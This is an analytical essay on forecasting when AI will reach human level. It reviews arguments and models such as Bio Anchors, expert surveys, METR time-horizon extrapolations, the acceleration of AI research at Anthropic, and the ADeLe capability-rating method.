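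AI can still cross the last part of the human range very quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs took about six months to go from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Anyone who started paying attention in 2015 would have thought the human range was tiny.

A defender of the argument could reply that these games mostly measure practice. Kasparov had studied chess since childhood and a beginner hasn't, whereas Yudkowsky was comparing their brains. This is a fair point about the diagram, but it makes the argument useless for predicting dates. To replace experts, an AI has to match what they can do after years of practice, and the chess data show that this can be far above a beginner's level.

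AI has been crossing human ranges much faster in recent years. On many standardised tests, OpenAI's models went from well below the median person to near the top within a year, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. AI has also been reaching human baselines sooner, which isn't the same as crossing the whole range. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a CBMM talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows that AI took until 2015 to reach human level on a benchmark from 1998, and that the wait has kept getting shorter for newer benchmarks.

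The most likely explanation is faster progress, not a narrow human range. Aschenbrenner estimates that computing power grew 10-fold to 30-fold per decade under Moore's law, the old trend in computer chips, but that the computing power used to train leading AI systems has been growing about 100,000-fold per decade. A range that would take 30 years to cross at the Moore's law rate would take only six to nine years at the newer rate, even without better methods. So the argument's conclusion may well be right for many tasks today, but only while developers can keep up this pace.

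### From mathematics to AI research

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, used to argue that models were held back by their poor ability to learn. In November 2026 Patel (2026) announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. The argument goes from one field to another, and then to all of them:

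1. In about three years, AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.
2. It improved so fast because mathematical problems are well defined and their solutions can be checked.
3. Much of AI research is like this too.
4. AI will therefore soon be as good at AI research as the best people.
5. It will then fit about as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year.
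6. Better AI research improves AI in every field, so AI will match the best human experts at everything by 2030.

The first premise is true. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026 OpenAI's system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize.

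The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that AI is automating proofs, but that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a million-dollar problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company will accept a training method that works even if nobody knows why. One standard measure of success is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which a computer can calculate automatically.

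Cindy Wu, a critic of the essay, wrote that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measurements that a model can't cheat on. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds by suggesting broader tests, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel also commissioned a study of what has made the first stage of training more effective since 2019. Better data explained more of the gains than better network designs, and the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate new text. Machine learning specialists can do that without expertise in other fields, so an AI that is good at machine learning might be able to as well.

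These are good reasons to think that AI research can be checked, but checking it often takes a lot of compute. A computer can verify a proof with little compute, but researchers eventually have to train a large model to find out whether a new training method works at that scale. Tests like the one with general relativity can show that a finished system is impressive, but they help little in choosing among a hundred ideas a company could try next.

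The fifth premise requires AI to make progress six times as fast, since about six years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-6. By the formula for a partly automated job, AI would have to take over at least five-sixths of the work, even if it did its share instantly. If a quarter of the time went on waiting for experiments to finish, progress could be at most four times as fast. AI might get around this by finding ways to learn more from smaller experiments.

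Patel has evidence that the process has started. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Patel also cites METR's November study of Anthropic, but even a doubling in the pace of progress is much less than a sixfold speed-up.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what would happen if AI systems did the research with a fixed amount of computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks better AI would probably use those resources so much more efficiently that progress would keep accelerating for a long time. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence for this, and gives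 it a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

Measurements from AI companies can't yet show how far automated research would get without additional computing power, because the companies keep adding more.

Erdil also has an older argument about the economy, from Metacast's podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, where he and Tamay Besiroglu were guests. One of them compares very smart AI to horsepower in the Industrial Revolution. Steam engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and people who had looked only at horsepower would have missed most of what changed. This is a reason to expect AI to match human experts before it transforms the economy. It doesn't count against Patel's prediction about AI research, which needs only the AI companies to change.

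Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that claims like Patel's combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. AI's progress in mathematics is strong evidence about the direction, since it shows that AI can go from beginner to expert in a difficult field. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI will improve in a field where each experiment takes weeks.

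### Whether human-level AI is already here

Some people think that there is no date left to predict. In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego argued in a comment in the journal Nature that AI already has human-level general intelligence. In outline:

1. General intelligence means being able to do a wide range of cognitive tasks reasonably well. It doesn't require perfection, or being good at everything, since no person is.
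2. We judge whether other people are intelligent by what they say and do, and should judge machines the same way.
3. By that standard, the best language models do a wide enough range of tasks well enough.
4. They therefore have general intelligence.

Turing's test supports the third premise. In an experiment published in 2025, people held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at once. When researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, people took it for the human 73% of the time, far above the error rate Turing had predicted.

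The comment is right that people often hold AI to a standard that no human meets. A physicist who can't speak Mandarin still has general intelligence, so one missing skill can't disqualify a machine either. But the ability to learn matters more than a skill like speaking Mandarin, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5 couldn't retain anything new. A person with that problem would still be intelligent but would struggle to hold down most jobs.

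Patel gives a more practical reply, though it wasn't addressed to the comment. Patel still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because, although it can solve a million-dollar mathematics problem, "it can’t be my video editor". Chen and colleagues could accept these facts and keep their conclusion, because they never claimed that AI could do every job. For the same reason, their conclusion has little bearing on when AI will replace video editors or AI researchers, which still has to be forecast separately.

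### What a child can do

Sceptics have an argument of their own that goes from a comparison to a date, or at least to a long wait:

1. AI fails at something that a child can do.
2. Whatever fails at something a child can do is less intelligent than a child.
3. AGI would have to be at least as intelligent as an adult.
4. AGI is therefore far off.

Other versions use animals. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Yann LeCun considered AI dumber than a cat.

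The second premise and the school-grades argument both assume, as a single scale of intelligence does, that the same tasks are hard for people and machines. Aschenbrenner saw GPT-4 pass difficult exams and inferred that it had roughly the abilities of a student who passes them, while the sceptic sees it fail an easy task and infers that it can't do hard ones. An AI that could solve the Navier–Stokes problem but couldn't edit videos would be a counterexample to both inferences.

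The conclusion also doesn't follow, because being less intelligent than a child today doesn't show how long AI will take to catch up. Kannegieter's 2024 article cited the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, on which the best AI scored 43% and people averaged 84%, as evidence that language models can't reason. Five months later, OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than 43%, and with more computing power it passed the human average. Kannegieter also cited arithmetic, where GPT-4 got less than 10% of problems right when the numbers had five or more digits.

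Other sceptical predictions about specific abilities have done just as badly. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI wouldn't solve a major open mathematics problem until about 2054. In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

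The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a better point about the burden of proof. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he says that discussing the dangers of superintelligence without explaining how anyone would build it is like explaining at a bioethics conference how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. Patel's essay is an attempt to explain how. But Newport also wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations, and within months AI agents had written a C compiler.

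Sceptics have done better at predicting AI's effects in the world. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, says they were right. Kannegieter's doubts about AGI by 2027 could still prove justified.

Some sceptics think that current methods can't lead to human-level AI, so they don't rely on particular failures. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares human-level intelligence to the Moon and today's AI to aeroplanes. Brooks argues that no amount of work on aeroplanes would have got anyone to the Moon, since that took rockets. Brooks acknowledges that the belief came before the analogy.

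If Brooks is right, steady progress on benchmarks is poor evidence that AGI is close. But the analogy doesn't show that AGI is far away either, because somebody might invent the rocket next year. Brooks writes that we don't know how to build human-level intelligence and so can't estimate how hard it will be, which undermines his claim that it will be out of reach "for a long, long time". A commenter on Newport's essay who works on superintelligence safety also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, but still puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at about 50%, because tens of thousands of researchers would look for another method.

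### Slogans and moving thresholds

Many public predictions about AI are too vague to be premises in any argument. The table gives some well-known ones.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Elon Musk | AI will probably be "smarter than any one human" by the end of 2025 | At which tasks |
| April 2024 | Yann LeCun | Human-level AI is still far off | How far off, and what would count |
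| January 2025 | Sam Altman (OpenAI) | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | In which jobs, and with how much supervision |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Whose code, and how much of it people have to fix |
| August 2025 | Sam Altman | Using GPT-5 is like talking to a PhD-level expert in anything | Which parts of an expert's work |

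*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". The last six words add emphasis but don't make the claim clearer, because the quote doesn't define that sense. It also notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Their predictions could still differ greatly, since "AGI" has several definitions.

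"PhD-level" is a loose phrase rather than a false one, because it is true on some reasonable readings and false on others. GPT-5 could answer exam questions as well as people with PhDs, but it couldn't take over their research. The phrase becomes misleading when a company has evidence only about exam questions and lets customers believe the model can take over research.

Musk's prediction is harder to judge. He was obviously predicting something new, though on a loose enough reading the calculator had made the prediction true decades earlier. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Axios that such an AI would have to be better than people at dealing with completely new problems. By any standard that demanding, the prediction was wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed, along with Altman's about agents and Amodei's about code.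 The verdict on Amodei's depends on whose code counts. AI certainly didn't write 90% of the world's code in 2025, but its share could have been much closer to that at an AI company.

"Just autocomplete" is the critics' equivalent of "PhD-level". "Autocomplete" fairly describes the main phase of a language model's training, but "just" implies that such a system can't do anything very clever, which doesn't follow. To predict the next line of a correct proof that nobody has written yet, a system has to be able to find the proof. The phrase also leaves out reinforcement learning.

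Both sides also change what would count as human level. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that people were already watering AGI down to mean a really good chatbot, when he meant a system that could fully automate his friends' jobs. OpenAI has since declared the era of AGI based on a score on puzzle games. Optimists also move the date of a forecast without changing its wording. According to the forum scorecard's table of forecasts, Musk's deadline had slipped by a year by mid-2026, to the end of 2026.

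Sceptics tend to raise the threshold after AI has reached it. Kannegieter wrote that tests like ARC-AGI-1 measure "what matters for AGI", but when o3 did well on those puzzles, few of the people who had cited them against AI in 2024 concluded that AGI had arrived. Changing one's mind about a test can be reasonable. People once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, until the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 without it. But anyone who drops a test because AI has passed it should also stop using AI's earlier failures on it as evidence.

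Vague statements can still be informative. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the last 18 months, and that reading their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have given fairly accurate forecasts. The general public and professional forecasters mostly underestimated progress.

Forecasters can make predictions that are harder to reinterpret. At the end of their discussion, Patel asked Erdil and Kokotajlo what they expected from 2027. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence. Erdil expected AI that can beat any video game on the large online shop Steam, and robots that can do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

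## Forecasting models that use human ability as the finish line

Most numerical forecasts of human-level AI start with something measurable, such as computing power or the length of tasks AI can complete. Forecasters decide how much of it would make an AI as good as a person, then use its rate of growth to work out when AI will reach that level. The arithmetic is usually simple, but forecasters disagree about how much is needed to match a person and whether progress will continue at the same rate.

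### Computing power and the brain

Hans Moravec, the roboticist behind Moravec's paradox, made one of the best-known early estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain. In a 1998 article he started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood fairly well what it does. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match a retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second for a whole brain. Moravec expected affordable computers to reach that level in the 2020s.

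The hardware Moravec predicted arrived roughly on time. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about ten times as many simple operations per second as he estimated would be needed, though they aren't quite the same kind of operation. But a computer that powerful still needs a human-level program to run, and Moravec's calculation offers no way to estimate how long it will take to get one.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to fill this gap by estimating the computing power it would take to train an AI, rather than to run it. Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at the forecast, which worked like this:

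1. Estimate how much computation the training would take, using several comparisons with biology, or "biological anchors". The main ones assume an AI that does about as much computation as a human brain. The amount of training then depends on whether the AI has to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years.
2. Combine the estimates, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.
3. Estimate how fast effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of training) is growing.
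4. Find the year in which developers will have enough.

GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, took about 10²³ operations to train. The finish line was roughly twelve factors of ten away. If effective compute grows by a factor g every year, the wait is

years = 12 / log₁₀ g.

Cotra assumed growth of about 3.6-fold a year, which gives 22 years. In the full model, spending growth eventually slows, so its dates were later. An earlier Astral Codex Ten post gives the results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

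Effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI data that John Crox used in a 2025 review of a similar model by Tom Davidson. At that rate, the wait in the formula is 12 years instead of 22. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were quite accurate. The big mistake was expecting training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they became three times as efficient.

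Cotra based that number mainly on a paper about image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation researchers needed to match a particular network fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. The adjustment made the forecast worse but wasn't the main problem, since effective compute would still have grown only about 4.7-fold a year at the paper's own rate. Later research found that, compared with easy tasks like this one, efficiency improves up to ten times as fast on hard tasks, where there are still plenty of easy gains to find.

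Cotra had written that she had done "very little research" into this part of the model. Critics mostly attacked the anchors, some of which were very strange. One was the total computation in the brains of all animals in evolutionary history, nearly all of it in nematode worms. But the anchors mattered much less than the growth rate. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in the finish line moves the date by only one year. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans over hours or days, would hardly have changed the result.

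When Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's model, the model predicted AGI in 2030, so one bad input can account for most of the difference between the old forecasts and today's. The corrected date agrees with what many forecasters now believe, but it could still be wrong, because AGI hasn't arrived and nobody knows whether a brain's worth of computation is the right finish line.

### Asking experts

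Forecasters can also ask the people who build AI instead of using a forecasting model. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They randomly gave each researcher one of two descriptions of full human parity. With both descriptions, they asked researchers to consider what would be feasible rather than what companies would adopt.

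| Milestone | What unaided machines can do better and more cheaply than human workers | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | 2116 |

The two dates are 69 years apart and in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than machines that can do every task.

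Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the difference must come from the questions, not from one group being more optimistic about AI. The researchers who got the occupations version began with questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work will probably think of more obstacles to automation than someone asked about "every task".

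The answers aren't stable over time either. The 2022 survey gave dates of 2060 and 2164, which moved 13 and 48 years earlier, to 2047 and 2116, within about a year. Experts in AI research aren't necessarily good at forecasting it. The 2024 survey, for example, put AI's first solution to a major mathematics problem in about 2054. A survey is good evidence of what researchers think, but anyone who quotes the 2047 date without the 2116 one is choosing a finish line without telling the reader.

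### From task length to an automated programmer

The most influential recent forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote in January 2026 that the most important results of the original research were the long-run doubling time and the date when the trend would reach one month of work (167 hours), which was 2030.

A forecaster predicting when AI will replace programmers then has to decide what horizon an AI would need. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, calls its finish line the Automated Coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition clearly compares AI with people, but no benchmark measures it, so the forecasters have to guess which horizon corresponds to it.

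*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much these guesses can move. Daniel Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years. In April he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four after METR's revised test showed faster growth. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

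Moving the finish line from three years to one removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, that shortens the forecast by about six months. METR's data supported the change in the doubling time, but the change in the finish line was a judgement about how good one model seemed.

Others use a much closer finish line. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated to the point when AI reaches 80% success on month-long tasks, because AI might then start to speed up AI research substantially. Assuming that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 170 days, that point was four years away in August 2025.

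### How far the finish line moves the date

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose this trend continues unchanged. The wait for a horizon of H hours is then

months = 3.6 × log₂(H/27).

Reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would take about 9 months, and reaching 125 working years (at 2,000 hours a year) would take about 47 months. So a forecaster would expect AI to match human programmers in August 2027 if they think that requires a one-month horizon, or in October 2030 if they think it requires a 125-year horizon.

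ErnestScribbler's analysis found that consistent errors in METR's human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In this example, such an error moves either date by 3.6 × log₂ 2.3, or about 4 months. The choice between the two finish lines matters far more, moving the date by 38 months. The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, so it only illustrates how sensitive the dates are and isn't a forecast.

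Kwa warns that changing the single number behind this assumption can move the AI Futures model's date from 2028 to 2050. The number determines whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the one before. In the same example, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and the table shows the waits if each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

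| Finish line | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 9 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 17 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 125 years (250,000 hours) | 27 months | 47 months | 90 months |

Which is true hardly matters for the nearest finish line, because it is fewer than three doublings away. The furthest is 13 doublings away, so a small change in the length of each adds up to a difference of more than five years. In the 10% shorter case, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 36 months, after which the horizon is infinite. That result is odd but not absurd, given Kwa's point that AGI would arguably have an infinite horizon.

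When Kwa wrote, AI had further to go and the doubling time looked longer, so Kwa's range of dates was wider than the one in the table. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has relied more on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, partly because nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder.

### Choosing between curves

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that past data don't show whether the doublings are getting shorter. It reanalyses METR's results with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Unlike METR's method, which treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, the reanalysis lets their difficulty vary. It then fits four curves to the growth of AI ability over time.

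All four curves fit the data about equally well. The table gives the average date when each curve reaches each of two finish lines at a 50% success rate, with 95% ranges in brackets. The post connects the 125-year line with the AI Futures model.

| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (constant doubling time) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
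| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic (steadily speeding up) | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating (levelling off) | Almost never | Almost never |

The ranges are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats METR's human times as exact. The post also includes a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date. The data had almost no effect on the estimate of that date, which stayed close to the analyst's initial assumption.

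A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019, and that some of the curves would fit the early years badly. The post's author then refitted all four to the longer record and again found little difference between them. Leaving out the early models seems reasonable anyway, since the rate of progress changed in 2024 and none of these smooth curves can fit a sudden change.

The post is less convincing when it claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. It distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from one picked at random. Suppose a model has an 80% chance at the average one-hour task, 95% at an easy one and 35% at a hard one. It would succeed on 65% of an equal mix of easy and hard tasks. Hard tasks lower the success rate by more than easy ones raise it, so the 80% horizon is shorter for random tasks.

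METR's researchers agreed that random tasks are the right standard, but said their method is already close to it because they fit its curve to tasks of every difficulty. The author accepted that the post had misdescribed the method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons for recent AI systems about twice as long as METR's. In the post's analysis, the choice between average and random tasks moves the dates by 10 to 20 months.

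In April 2026, Epoch AI applied a stricter test to four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizon, a combination of mathematics benchmarks, and a coding benchmark called WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to the earlier part of each data set and checked how well they predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. A flexible curve can fit past data well just by following the noise, but it will then usually predict badly.

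Progress had sped up on all of them except WeirdML. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best on those three measures. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which isn't what developers have been training them for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in speed would be hard to detect.

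If the pair of lines is right, AI moved to a faster but steady pace in 2024, and a constant doubling time is a reasonable assumption for now. But several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. Curves with similar forecasts for the next six months can still reach a distant finish line years apart.

### Predictions for 2026

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, a little above METR's trend. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra went higher because progress might have sped up, and gave a 60% chance that the result would be between about 15 and 40 hours.

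The 27 hours that METR reported in November come from its new tasks, whereas this forecast and Cotra's March revision to more than 100 hours were both about the old kind. The result therefore doesn't directly show that this forecast was right and the revision wrong. If Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February had doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 70 hours by late November. Either the same models have shorter horizons on the new tasks than on the old ones, or the 12-hour estimate was too high, which is quite possible given its wide confidence interval.

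The doubling time is a little easier to check. *METR Time Horizons*, another forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.5 months and expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It reasoned that developers had been rapidly increasing the computing power for reinforcement learning from a low level, and that once this made up a large share of their total spending, it could no longer grow faster than the total. The argument is sensible, but METR's November estimate of 3.6 months shows no clear sign of a slowdown so far. The post also allowed that progress might not slow, because AI might become useful enough to speed up AI research.

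### The speed of research at Anthropic

METR published direct evidence on that possibility in November 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the current rate of improvement in Anthropic's models with the earlier rate. The comparison doesn't require finding the point at which an AI equals a programmer, or paying people to do month-long tasks.

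METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for such work. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

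Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than others.

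*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Readers can't fully check this reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

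Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the evidence from public models alone could fit a one-off jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The evidence from unreleased internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

The assessment still has some of the problems of human comparisons. Its index consists of benchmark scores, mostly on tasks with clear answers, and "twice as fast" is meaningful only if equal distances on the index represent equal amounts of progress, which Lewis disputes. But the finding has a big advantage over a time horizon because it measures an effect that AI already has on real research, so forecasters don't have to guess what a test score would mean for an AI company.

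### From a doubled pace to a date

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Suppose growing training compute and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. If total progress doubles to four units and training compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, which means research on methods is going three times as fast.

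That research also requires computing power for experiments. In a simple model, its speed is

√(L × E),

where L is how much work the researchers get done and E is the computing power for experiments, both compared with what they would otherwise have been. If E is 1, L has to be 9 for research to go three times as fast. Cotra's range is about 4 to 9, which she raises to roughly 10 because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. That is close to 10, but developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down.

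Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that although METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, more computing power for experiments probably explains part of it. If Anthropic had four times as much computing power for experiments as the old trend would have provided, L would have to be only 2.25 instead of 9.

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines in response to METR's finding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all of them think one will probably arrive in 2027,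 unless developers or governments deliberately slow down.

This forecast needs a human finish line again. Lifland and colleagues say that a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They use several methods to estimate when this will happen:

- They extrapolate "research taste", an AI's skill at choosing research directions and experiments, in a straight line. This gives July or September 2027.
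- They extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, which gives late 2027.
- They extrapolate employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, which gives mid-2028.
- They run their full model many times with different assumptions and keep only the runs in which AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Half of these runs reach the finish line by February 2027.

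The methods agree fairly well, but most of them depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. If those sources are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong together. The last method also keeps runs that the forecasters considered very unlikely in August. This is the correct way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically sound, but if the surprise came from something the model leaves out, such as an unusual increase in computing power for experiments, the method will keep the wrong runs. When Lifland and colleagues also require a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted dates get later.

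They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Tadepalli's other objection is to this step. People who expect a long wait often accept that AI will automate AI research soon, but doubt that an automated researcher could quickly master fields where data takes a long time to collect. METR's evidence is only about AI research, so it shouldn't change the mind of anyone who holds this view.

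## How to make the comparison more rigorous

Most forecasts of human-level AI depend on a threshold at which an AI equals a person, and forecasters usually have to guess where it is. Several research groups are trying to replace "human level" with claims that others can check, such as which questions an AI can answer and how many people could answer them too.

### Rating the questions as well as the answers

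A benchmark score alone is hard to interpret because it depends on how difficult the questions are. Microsoft's *ADeLe* points out that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measure the difficulty of the questions first. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has four steps:

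1. Rate every question on 18 demands, from 0 (the question doesn't require this at all) to 5 or more. Eleven of the demands are mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are kinds of knowledge. The other two are volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need, and atypicality, which is how unusual the question is.
2. Give all the questions to an AI model.
3. For each demand, plot how often the model succeeds at each level, leaving out questions on which some other demand has a higher level.
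4. Read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time. This is its ability on that demand.

In one classic question, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for the marble. This question might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for working with numbers.

Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. That required almost 290,000 ratings, far too many to pay people for, so OpenAI's GPT-4o did the rating. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (average correlation 0.86).

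A model's 18 abilities make up its capability profile. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four of the demands, and a new question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. We can tell from the profile that the model will probably fail because the question requires far more of the second ability than the model has.

Unlike an ordinary score, an ability also doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the questions that mainly tested knowledge of the natural sciences, and its ability in that area was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Its ability would also stay the same when newer models took the test, whereas adding models to a factor analysis can change every model's results.

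### How well ADeLe predicts success

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models to see whether a question's demand ratings, together with how easy it was to guess, could predict if a model would get it right. They measured the quality of the predictions with a statistic called AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right had been given a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random predictions score 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1.

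The table compares ADeLe with a more compute-intensive method, which trains a language model to make the predictions from the text of the questions. The averages give more weight to the stronger models.

| Questions to predict | ADeLe's ratings | Language model trained on the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
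| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

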